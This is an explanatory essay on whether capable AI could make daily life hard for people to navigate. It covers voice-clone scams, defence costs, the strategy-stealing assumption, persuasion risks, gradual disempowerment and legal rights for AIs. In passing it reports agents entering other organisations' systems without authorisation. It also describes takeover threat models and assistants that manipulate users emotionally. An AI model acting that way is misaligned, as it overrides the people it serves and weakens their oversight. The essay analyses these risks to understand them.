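# Whether economies and societies could become hard for people to navigate once machines match or exceed human intelligence

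## What the worry is and what it assumes

An economy or society is *hard to navigate* when ordinary people cannot tell whom to trust or get what they need without an unbearable burden. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that machines at least as capable as people will make societies hard to navigate. They expect that some of these machines will work against people, and that guarding against them will take an ever larger share of everyone's money, time, privacy and freedom of contact, until daily life is either burdensome or possible only with a machine as go-between.

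Phone scams are already a small version of the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* describes a caller who sounds like a grandson in trouble, begs for secrecy, and asks for a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift cards, which are all hard to get back. A program can imitate the grandson using a short clip of his voice, perhaps from something he posted online. David Hutton of Bedford, New Hampshire, gave $15,000 in cash to a courier after hearing what he took for his son's voice, according to Townhall's *Scammers Can Use Your Loved One's Voice to Extort You for Cash* (2026). That $15,000 is a *direct loss*, meaning what a successful attack takes from its victim.

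The FTC advises hanging up and calling the grandson on a number known to be right, asking him something only he could answer, or trying another relative. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a marketing professor's advice that every family agree on a safe word. Checks like these can work. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes how, in 2024, a Ferrari executive asked a caller posing as the company's chief to name a book the real chief had recently recommended, and the caller could not. But nobody knows in advance which call is fake, so people who want this protection must check the real calls too. A daughter who really has had an accident must wait while her mother looks for the number. *Defence cost* means the money, time and privacy people give up for protection, along with the services they are refused and the activities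 they forgo, whether or not an attack ever comes.

Rough arithmetic shows how widely the second kind of cost can spread. Suppose a check takes $5 worth of time and trouble, a successful fake call takes $15,000 from the victim, and 36% of people would fall for a fake they did not check. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about one such call in a thousand is fake, since 5 / (0.36 × 15,000) is a little under 0.001. At that threshold, 999 of every thousand checks are on genuine relatives. The $5 is invented. The 36% comes from *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), in which 4,100 US adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. In the worst case, a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, 36.1% said they would comply or were unsure. TechRadar points out that this measures what people said they would do,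 not whether they handed over money. Even if the true figure were a tenth as high, checking would be worthwhile once about one call in a hundred was fake.

The experiment also revealed a problem for honest callers. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, reports that listeners identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time but human voices as human only 24.3–45.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to general suspicion, not skill at detection. When such suspicion becomes a rule, it produces *wrongful refusal*, in which a defence aimed at attackers blocks an honest person. *Screening* is the wider term for any test or requirement meant to let wanted people through and keep others, or machines, out. Ringing back on a known number is a very mild form of screening.

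### Adversaries, complexity and dependence

An *AI adversary* is a capable machine acting against a person's interests, whether a criminal, a firm or a state directs it or it pursues aims of its own. A pricing system that works out the most a particular customer will pay is an adversary to that customer, even if it breaks no law. The essay Keep The Future Human warns that advanced systems could flood communication with realistic but false or manipulative material until nobody can tell what is human, factual or trustworthy. It also argues that some social arrangements work only because certain acts take effort, and that machines could make those acts trivially easy. For instance, an employer can learn something about an applicant from a careful job application partly because writing fifty of them is tedious.

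Complexity and speed can make a society hard for people to navigate even when nobody means harm. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other AI researchers, Christiano (2023) imagined AI systems that run warehouses, make most trades, handle complicated litigation and write most code, while the people in those fields rely on still more AI systems to understand what is happening. He does not think this is inherently bad. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does, though in his scenario that somebody is no longer human. Other AI systems would also catch and correct most bad behaviour by AI, since people would be too slow and would know too little.

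The obvious answer to both troubles is an *AI agent*, a machine that acts for a person or organisation, for example by buying, bargaining or filtering messages. An *unaided person*, someone without a machine to advise or represent them, has to deal with the false grandson's call alone, while a good agent might block the call before the phone rings. This only works if the agent is *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what the people it serves want, and its owner may find it hard to tell whether it is.

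*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, quotes an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose one of many adult applicants to run it. He has no adult ally, and he cannot tell from interviews, work trials or references which applicants have his interests at heart and which are only good at seeming to. A companion page makes the same point with a child monarch, whose official power is of little use when his advisers are far more competent than he is.

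Lucas Olson, a fraud analyst, warns in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Holiday Scammers Are On The Hunt* that AI agents cannot yet make purchases securely or reliably, and that consumers are liable for the agents' mistakes.

AI Impacts records the reply that people already own software far better than they are at many things, and that it does not generally seem to disempower them. That is fair for a route planner, whose users can see whether they have arrived. It is less reassuring when an agent picks an insurance policy, because users find out whether it chose well only years later, if at all.

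### Why this is neither mass unemployment nor takeover

AI Impacts' *List of possible risks from AI* (2023) puts scams, deepfakes and the difficulty of knowing what is real under misinformation, and lists mass unemployment separately. It is right to separate them, because either problem can occur without the other. A retired teacher with a secure pension has no job to lose, but she might still be unable to rent a flat or hire a plumber without an expensive check. A society could also lose most of its jobs and stay easy to live in, provided that honest institutions shared out the proceeds.

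The worry also doesn't require a machine takeover. In Christiano's scenario, one misbehaving AI system is generally not a problem, because many others would oppose it or flag it to people. Catastrophe requires the most capable systems to turn against people at roughly the same time. The worry about navigation starts earlier, while the opposing systems still work as intended, because people have to pay for those systems and submit to their checks. A country could have elections, open courts and no machine rebellion, and its citizens could still spend a fifth of their working day proving who they are.

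### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. A reconstruction might run:

1. Many capable machines will act against some people's interests.
2. Unaided people cannot reliably detect or resist them.
3. Protection has costs of its own.
4. Those costs grow faster than incomes and defensive tools improve.
5. They fall harder on people than on machines, because people cannot be copied, patched or sped up.

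If all five premises hold, ordinary people face a growing burden that they can escape only by handing their affairs to machines or by no longer dealing with strangers. This conclusion depends mostly on premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 alone describe a world with locks, passwords and bank fraud departments, which people have put up with for a long time.

Crime figures, incident reports and estimates of what attacks cost the attacker all bear on premise 1. Heiding and colleagues estimate in their summary that a human telephone fraudster at US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice models they tested would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the tool would cost about $16,120, so a fraudster using one of those three models would need 226 to 655 days of non-stop calling to recover that cost. These returns are close to break-even, so the paper attributes the present risk to cheap automation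 rather than superhuman persuasion. Attackers do not seem to need the best models either. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw one type of phishing (fraud by deceptive message) rise by 1,380% in early 2026 compared with the second half of 2025, though most cybercriminals lack the money and computing power for the most advanced systems. Huntress's figure covers only that type and counts attacks rather than losses. Evidence about firms that act against their own customers would have to come from prices, contracts and audits, because people do not report bad bargains as crimes.

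Controlled experiments can test premise 2. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants. Messages that a fully automated system tailored to each recipient got 54% to click, the same share as messages from human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners sorted human from synthetic voices in scam scripts at close to chance, with moderate to high confidence in their answers. That sample is tiny, and such studies measure whether people can detect a scam, not whether they can resist it. A mother who hangs up and rings her daughter can resist a scam without detecting the fake voice or using a machine, but participants who are only asked to judge a recording don't have that option.

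Few people dispute premise 3, but how large the effect is remains an open question. Useful evidence would include how much time people spend on verification, what fees they pay, what personal data they give up, and how many honest people screening turns away.

Premise 4 is about rates of growth, so a single year's figures are not enough to test it. The telephone example shows why the burden of checking does not automatically grow with the number of attacks. Once a family checks every request for money, ten times as many fake calls add some nuisance but require no new kind of check. The burden grows steeply only if attackers defeat the easy check and force people to use a harder one. The FTC's advice hints at how that could happen. It notes that scammers may already know family details from social media or a relative's hacked email, which weakens the private question but not the call to a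 known number. The growth therefore depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Recent figures show no clear trend. ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with $893 million in reported losses, while the Daily Caller News Foundation cites a 2026 poll in which fraudsters had targeted 84% of American adults, slightly fewer than the year before.

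Testing premise 5 requires comparing people and machines under the same attack, preferably with time for both to learn. One result from the voice experiment supports the premise. People who used AI often were no better at spotting AI voices (51.2%) than people who never used it (54.4%), so exposure alone did not make people harder to fool. A software repair, by contrast, can reach every copy of a program in a day, but so can a flaw, and a trick that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the rest. The premise does not depend on superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that machines with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people and command more resources. The *strategy-stealing assumption* concerns whether people could respond by copying the machines' methods. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence,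 a similarly sized group of people has an analogous one.

### AI capability in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability is the *50% time horizon*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none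 of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. However, a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and concluded that increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

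Naam dissents most sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's work to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real jobs than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. METR's separate study of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, supports the other side. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in control of the work. Naam and METR may both be right, since a model can improve quickly on a benchmark and still do poorly on a messy job.

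The lag in judgment matters to anyone hoping an AI agent will protect them. A fraudster learns within hours whether the money came, so fraud resembles the checkable tasks on which models improve fastest. An agent that advises on whom to trust may never get feedback when it is wrong. If the lag persists, it could favour attackers, though METR's tasks concern AI research and do not test this.

As for machines that act outside anyone's instructions, several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and President Trump opposed.

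## Arguments that protection would cost people more than machines

The most careful argument that protection is a greater burden on people than on machines comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), an essay mainly about who will shape the far future. Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021), starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%, and asks whether people should expect to keep their share.

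Jessica Taylor had argued that people who start with 99% of resources, against an AI with 1%, should be able to keep 99% of influence, and Christiano builds on her argument. Suppose the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then a hundred equal players are using the same strategy to compete for shares of a fixed total. Each can expect to finish with 1%, so the 99 human groups can expect to keep 99% between them.

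The argument depends on the "if", which is the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence has to be *flexible*, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and does not imply theft. In the comments on the essay, Christiano explains that an aligned AI only has to use whatever procedure its rival used to find its plan, and need not watch the rival. If an unaligned system would get rich by trading shares, an aligned one can trade in the same way and pay the profits to its owners.

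Christiano regards the assumption as a reasonable default but lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not learn to build aligned AI at all. Four others concern what it takes to keep people safe, even when their AI is aligned.

The simplest of these is *human fragility*. People have to stay alive, and an attacker can exploit that. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden adds that some values need living people to work out how resources should eventually be used. A machine with a fixed goal doesn't need people for this.

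*Persuasion as fragility* extends the point from bodies to minds. If a woman's AI serves whatever she wants, an attacker who can change what she wants doesn't need to kill her or break into her AI. Christiano thinks isolation would be an effective defence, because someone who talks to others only in tightly controlled settings leaves few channels for manipulation. But people may refuse to live like that. He suggests they might accept physical seclusion from something frightening, yet find cutting off contact with other people a much greater sacrifice.

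*Asymmetric persuasion* works because some positions are easier to argue for than others. Where human support still matters, as in an election, attackers gain followers by arguing for one of the easier positions. A group with a harder position cannot copy this strategy by switching to an easier one, because it would give up the values it was trying to promote.

Lastly, people have *other preferences* besides long-run influence, such as comfort, leisure and a clear conscience, and whatever they spend on these they cannot spend on competing. Christiano expects this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai called that too glib. If people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long run, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the future might have been worth.

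In daily life, the persuasion failure and the preferences failure amount to much the same thing. Isolation deprives people of company, which is a large part of what they want their resources for. A machine that wants only to accumulate loses nothing by ignoring every message from strangers. This is a good reason to believe premise 5, that defence costs fall harder on people than on machines, but it assumes the machine has no dealings with strangers. A machine that buys, sells or bargains has to read what strangers send it or lose trade, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material. If machines in commerce turned out to be as easy to mislead as people are, most of the asymmetry would disappear, though people would still mind being alone more than machines would.

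### Protection that its owner cannot follow

Dai's main objection concerns premise 2, that unaided people cannot resist. He sees a tension between making an AI defer to its owner and making it competitive. People make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than a rival with no owner to consult. An AI limited to actions its owner can understand also cannot match a rival whose strategy no human could understand.

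If a woman's AI agent advises her to stop dealing with her landlord's letting company for three weeks, and its reasons run to four hundred pages, she can refuse and carry the risk herself, or agree to something she has not understood. Christiano's answer, in earlier work that Dai quotes, is that other AI systems help the owner judge a proposal as if she were as clever as they are, even though she doesn't grasp all of it. He also says that the wishes he has in mind are broad, closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company".

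The answer may well rescue the strategy-stealing assumption, but it helps less with the worry about navigation, because the woman now needs one machine to protect her and several more to help her judge whether to believe it. This works only if the advisers are honest and do not all make the same mistake. Dai's objection would lose most of its force if good defences turned out to be simple enough to explain, such as ringing back on a known number.

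### How a majority could lose ground

In an example with invented figures, all resources earn 10% a year. An adversary holding 1% of the world's resources reinvests everything and grows at 10%. People hold the other 99% but spend a fifth of their growth on defence, so they grow at 8%. Their holdings start out 99 times as large as the adversary's, and that ratio is multiplied by 1.08/1.10 each year. The adversary catches up after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.08) years, or about 250. If machines speed up the economy until the adversary grows at 100% a year and people at 80%, the adversary catches up in about 44 years.

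The result depends heavily on how much of their growth people give up:

| Share of growth spent on defence | Years to parity if the adversary grows 10% a year | Years to parity if it grows 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | about 1,010 | about 180 |
| One fifth | about 250 | about 44 |
| One half | about 99 | about 16 |

These figures assume that both sides earn the same return before defence, that the share spent on defence never changes, and that nobody taxes, robs or stops anybody else. They also assume that threatening people costs the adversary nothing, since it reinvests all it earns and people keep paying for defence regardless. In the first year, people would spend about 2% of everything they own on defence, nearly twenty times the adversary's whole income. An adversary could provoke such disproportionate spending only if attack were far cheaper than defence, or if people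 could not tell which strangers worked for it and so guarded against all of them, as with the telephone checks.

People can lose ground to machines without becoming poor. After 250 years at 8%, they would own more than two hundred million times what they started with. Their lives need not have become harder to navigate either, since defence took the same fifth of growth throughout. Premise 4 is stronger than anything in the illustration because it requires defence costs to grow faster than incomes. The arithmetic does support Christiano's concern about influence, since it shows that a small, steady handicap is enough to lose a very large lead, given time and no interference.

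### Whether the majority can simply stop the minority

Christiano himself expects people to interfere. He concludes that people with an overwhelming majority of resources do not have to outgrow a hostile minority, because they can stop it. The illustration seems to support him. In the slow version, the adversary needs about 130 years to reach a tenth of all resources, and until then people hold more than nine times as much as it does. Even in the fast version, reaching a tenth takes it about 23 years.

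The "people" in this argument are 99 groups, and a group that tries to stop the adversary uses its own resources but receives only about a 99th of the benefit. Finnveden points out in his comment that small groups generally have less reason to contribute to public goods, benefit from them anyway, and may end up with more than their share by leaving the work to others. States routinely deal with this problem by taxing everyone and hiring police, so it does not defeat the argument. It is harder to solve across borders, where no one can levy the tax.

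The majority may also fail to see itself as a majority, because no clear line separates the two sides. Christiano worries in the comments about people who hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Each of them moves wealth from the 99% to the 1%. Similarly, when a firm overcharges its customers, its shareholders and staff are part of the public that is supposed to stop it.

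Stopping a minority also requires finding it. If the adversary's machines pass for ordinary callers, customers and job applicants, the majority can find them only by inspecting everybody. People could then win the contest for influence and still live under constant checks. So the majority argument is a good reply to the fear of losing the future, but a much weaker one to the fear that life becomes hard to navigate. It would answer both if there were an easy way to identify hostile machines without disturbing honest people.

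### Defenders who have to obey the law

Even a united majority would need machines capable of stopping a hostile AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether defensive AI that does what its owners intend could hold off an AI capable of taking over the world. The post ends uncertain, in large part because the law limits what defensive systems can do. An attacking system can spread to any server it can hack and hire people with money from stolen accounts. A defensive system has to stay within the law because its owners are liable for what it does. A private security system has few legal options beyond its client's own computers. A police system can act only after somebody has broken a law, and only on its own state's territory.

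Legislators could loosen those rules. The post raises this possibility and notes that looser rules might themselves threaten citizens or reduce their quality of life. It gives no examples, but a defensive system might be allowed to read private messages, or to freeze any account it flagged as suspicious and give the reason only afterwards. Such measures could burden ordinary people even if no attacker ever reached them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains a related warning that AI systems which help governments make sense of vast data streams could also enable surveillance and social control.

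The argument depends on an offence-defence balance that favours attackers so heavily that lawful defence fails. One reason the post gives for taking that possibility seriously is what it calls the single domain theorem, which states that if an attacker can take over by winning in just one domain, success in all the others does not help the defender. That is reasonable for takeover, where a single defeat may be final, but it applies poorly to everyday fraud. A man who loses $15,000 to a scammer with a faked voice has been seriously harmed, but he still has his house and his vote, and he will probably check the next call. Societies can live with a defence that sometimes fails if the failures are small and people can recover from them.

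The post also lists advantages that lawful defenders have and attackers lack, such as legitimate money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. It tentatively favours several imperfect layers of defence.

Other writers disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it often favours attackers. Cures take longer to develop than the pathogens they are meant to stop, and operators of critical infrastructure leave software unpatched for years or even decades because the system can never be switched off or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. The software example weakens premise 5. People cannot be patched, but many machines apparently aren't either, so the contrast between them is smaller than the premise needs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects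 nine arguments that favour defence and nine that favour offence, without weighing them against each other. While the question remains unsettled, the case for harsh measures is conditional. It fails wherever ordinary lawful defence is good enough, and that may differ between bank fraud and engineered disease.

### Retreat into filtered company

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) explains how people might come to accept the isolation that Christiano expects them to resist. They would isolate themselves and their children out of fear of being manipulated.

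Barnes argues that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, since anyone easy to manipulate would have been worse off, and she finds no clear example of an easy, scalable way to change minds. She thinks persuasion is limited at present by the personal time it takes. A spouse or close friend probably influences people far more than an advertisement does, but nobody can give each of a million voters a charismatic friend. Machines might be able to, so she worries less about a single brilliant speech than about companions, tutors and assistants that people talk to for months.

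She defines three levels of ability:

- *Highly competent persuasion*: a person talks to an AI after a warning that it may lie and fake its evidence. Half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources, at least for the next few days.
- *Companion bot*: after some months, half of users have an emotional bond with an AI that affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever runs it fully controls those opinions.
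- *Assistant bot*: the AI is so reliable on matters that users can check for themselves that half of them also rely on it for matters they cannot check, and let it filter their news.

She gave chances of 15%, 30% and 30%, respectively, that each would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called the numbers "very made-up". The assistant is the most relevant to an unaided person's choices, because it honestly earns people's trust in one area and they then trust it in areas where nobody can test it.

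Barnes also gives a reason why persuasion might improve faster than honest explanation. To train a persuasive system, a developer only has to ask people whether it persuaded them. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a system to explain correctly takes experts who can check the explanation, and they are scarcer and cost more. If that cost difference lasts, it supports premise 4, since attackers would have the cheaper training signal.

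Persuasive machines help ideologies keep their followers and pass on their doctrines intact, and the ideologies that spread most aggressively gain most. People notice and fear that someone else's machine will win over them or their children, so they retreat, limiting what their families see to material that fits their own beliefs. In the extreme case, society divides into groups that hardly communicate. In her pessimistic scenario, after five years people protect themselves from bots mainly by trusting nobody they haven't met in person, and by ten years they may need protective filters to stay sane.

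In Barnes's optimistic scenario, most people also use a filter, a browser extension that removes advertising and anything not from a certified human or a certified truthful AI. In both scenarios, machines filter what reaches people, but the scenarios differ in whether those machines can be trusted. Barnes thinks that may depend on whether people adopt truthful filters before persuasion becomes powerful. If they do, the filters can protect them. If they don't, whoever controls the persuasion can corrupt the effort to build truthful filters.

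The scenario requires people to be persuadable enough to justify their fear, or at least to believe that they are. Barnes gives several reasons to doubt the danger. She thinks most past alarms about declining public reasoning were wrong, suspects that social media does not increase polarisation, and rates the threat at perhaps a tenth the size of the more usual fears about misaligned AI. Experiments can measure whether machines persuade people, but they are less useful for studying the fear itself, since people could retreat from a mostly imaginary danger and still suffer all the harms of retreating.

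Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes a stronger version of the fear from Dai, who imagines systems that can produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion to any audience. People could then not join any discussion, online or in person, without risking their values. A reply on the same page is that perhaps most people already live in that world, because taking arguments at face value is already a weakness for them, and so they ignore fancy arguments and consider who is speaking. This defence takes little effort and has a long history, but it depends on knowing who is speaking, and voice cloning makes that harder. As people rely more on identity instead of argument, they have a greater need to verify identity, and an honest stranger with a good argument has less chance of persuading them.

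### When everybody else uses a machine

The arguments so far all depend on there being attackers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any hostile act or sudden jump in capability, through many small and sensible decisions to let machines do things.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI systems handle more conversation, entertainment and social life, network effects will cause people who avoid them to lose more and more contact with everyone else. In a hypothetical school class of thirty families, if five let AI agents arrange outings and lifts, the other twenty-five hardly notice. If twenty-eight do, the agents settle each plan among themselves in seconds, and the remaining two families hear about it afterwards, if at all, even though no one chose to exclude them. Kulveit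 and colleagues go further, suggesting that important parts of culture may come to require AI mediation, with no viable way to opt out, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

They word this as a possibility and offer no evidence that it has begun. The comparison with lawyers is useful but imperfect. Many courts allow people to represent themselves, though doing so is usually unwise, so the law has become harder to navigate alone more than it has become impossible. Most people also need a lawyer only a few times in their lives, whereas they would need a mediator for culture every day. Most people do not regard the need for lawyers as a catastrophe, but they resent it when lawyers are too expensive or serve somebody else.

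The mediation claim therefore raises a worry about navigation only if the mediator is expensive or disloyal. If it is affordable and aligned, a person who cannot opt out of using it could still tell whom to trust and get what she needs. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that loyalty in each system is not enough, since they say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent the loss of influence they describe. That may be true of influence over a culture's direction, but it is less clearly true of practical tasks such as renting a flat.

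Another passage in the paper bears more directly on ordinary life. It concerns what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, the habits a society develops against a new danger, such as the wariness most people now have of spam. These habits took decades to form. If machines produce new dangers faster than people form habits, people's defenses will always be out of date. This argument is premise 4 with learning time in place of money. It would fail if the dangers were mostly variations on a few old ones, because a single habit would then work against many of them.

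The paper's other passage describes an extreme scenario in which financial markets move too quickly for people to take part, and the economy becomes too complex for anyone to make informed decisions in it or regulate it. People might have plenty of entertainment while machines outbid them for land and energy. But speed alone would not necessarily shut people out of markets. A pensioner who buys an index fund once a year doesn't compete with anyone on speed. Her position becomes difficult only if faster traders can exploit her slowness, or if no simple product is left that she can safely buy.

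### Owning something more capable than oneself

AI Impacts presents the most general version, an argument from inferiority. In this argument, machines become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them. The machines can often take further decisions that nobody gave them, because they are skilled at manipulating situations. Once machines make most decisions, people lose control of the future, and the future goes badly by human standards. AI Impacts gives driving as an early example, because human control of a car may soon be both rare and a disadvantage.

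AI Impacts notes that being cheaper or faster might be enough to make machines superior to people, even if they think no better. If a machine had no better judgment than its owner but could compare ten thousand insurance policies while she read one, she would still have little reason to choose for herself.

A worry about navigation doesn't need the last step. It depends mainly on the inference from "machines make most decisions" to "people lose control", which is open to question. A shareholder may make none of a company's decisions and still control it, as long as she can dismiss the directors and can tell when she should. The reply that superior software has not generally disempowered its owners draws on this kind of case, but it concerns software that makes decisions to carry out its owner's will. The reply therefore depends on the software being aligned, which has mostly been a safe assumption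 for ordinary software.

Past experience may be a poor guide here, for two reasons. First, Christiano observes in his talk that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that the work of understanding a domain and fitting AI to it is likely to be automated too. The people who installed earlier software usually knew the job it was replacing. Their successors may not, which would put them in the position of Cotra's young heir. Second, Richard Ngo, quoted by AI Impacts, describes personal assistants that manipulate their users emotionally, feed them biased information and are given more and more responsibility as a result. Unlike a calculator, an assistant that chooses what its owner reads could affect whether she ever thinks of replacing it.

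The argument from inferiority is even stronger where changing agents means losing years of records and contacts. It would fail if people could usually find out within a few months that an agent had served them badly and switch to another without losing much.

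## Arguments that law, AI agents and better defences would keep life manageable

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humanity could retire much as individuals do now, provided that people and machines live under the same law. Most retired people are weaker and slower than the younger people around them, and they do little paid work. Many own houses and savings, yet younger people do not band together to take these away.

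### Retirement among machines

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want friends nearby, cheap goods and little risk of theft or violence. Few would look for a nation of weak and stupid people, or consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. A person choosing where to retire would have the same priorities, but would care less whether the locals valued her skills.

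While machines are roughly as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be productive partners who settle disputes by law. Once they are vastly more capable, he mostly wants them to respect people's property. He is hopeful about this if the machines use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, presumably because they could not then discard it easily. People could live comfortably on their investments in a world too strange for them to run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that trade, contract, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

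In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson reports putting the comparison to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking what they own. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, offers an economic reason instead. He points out that the other 49 US states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's property, worth roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His main example is Soviet Russia, where, he says in the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the factories and land. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation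 cannot account for the whole fall.

Filan objects that Alaskans work and are much like other Americans, whereas machines could take the property of everyone who produces nothing without alarming any machine that does useful work. Assadi replies by imagining several grades of AI. The weakest grade will one day be obsolete too, and a rule that lets the useful rob the useless would then threaten its savings. This reply works only if machines expect better ones to replace them, and machines that engineers could upgrade indefinitely would have much less to fear. Assadi asks why engineers could not upgrade people as well. Filan thinks machines would be much easier to upgrade, since engineers can inspect their workings and keep records of their training.

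A reader of *Retiring Humans* doubted the comparison for another reason. The reader thought machines could unite along the obvious line between themselves and people. Assadi thinks this line would blur if machines joined organisations that include people and held property alongside them. He also argues that even fully rational parties often fail to unite, because they hide information from each other and cannot commit to keeping a bargain.

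Assadi's argument gives people more reason to expect safety from a general confiscation than from smaller thefts. Filan supposes that each AI has perhaps a 0.5% chance of taking something from people, after which the others have less reason to hold back. If 100 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one takes something is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 500 AIs, it is about 92%. Assadi finds Filan's scenario somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another. Even if governments follow his advice, he puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10%, mainly because a single AI that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy would not need anyone's trust.

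Assadi also observes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, although it is far better organised than he is. But a state with power over both of them can punish Amazon. A comment under Hanson's essay similarly argues that a law shared with machines must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. The comparison with retirees is also limited, because swindlers still phone them even though nobody confiscates their houses. A legal system can protect ownership very well and still leave people to deal with constant trickery.

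### Whether fear of punishment keeps people honest

A shared law also has to restrain machines that would gain by breaking it. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that the law could restrain most of them if AI agents had some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips would then do better to buy them than to steal them, because theft would risk imprisonment or deactivation, which would interrupt its collecting.

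In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that punishment explains why people behave. He says theft doesn't normally occur to him, so he has no need to weigh up whether it is worthwhile. He thinks the same is true of most people, who care strongly about doing what looks good to those they respect. Byrnes estimates that about 1% of people lack this motive. He says the other 99% will expose and punish offenders even when they lose something by doing so, which makes it comparatively easy to have honest police and judges. He does not expect powerful AIs to share the motive. If nearly everyone lacked it, a legal system would have to treat everyone, including its own guards, as a potential thief.

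Barnett replies that people rarely cheat because institutions have evolved to make cheating fail. When cheating works, it spreads, as it did when students began using ChatGPT for their schoolwork. Societies then change the rules until cheating stops working. He suggests schools might require students to do all their work in person, under supervision and without AI.

The school example supports Barnett's account of why cheating spreads, though he gives no figures for how many students cheat. Under his remedy, even students who never cheated can no longer write their essays at home, and the school has to pay someone to watch them. Institutions could stop machine fraud with similar measures and still make life harder to navigate.

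Byrnes imagines a ruthless AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If the courts confiscated everything it owned when they caught it, it could still expect to finish with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its starting wealth. Confiscation alone would deter a risk-neutral AI only if the chance of detection were above 50%. Deactivation would add to the penalty, but not by much for an AI with copies elsewhere. Everyday fraud is easier to hide than a pandemic, so to deter it courts would need far better detection or penalties many times larger than the gain.

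Barnett and Byrnes could both be partly right. People may obey the law out of habit because earlier generations were punished for disobeying, and this habit reduces the need for enforcement. Machines without the habit would benefit from the light checking until people noticed and increased it for everyone.

### Institutions that no longer need people

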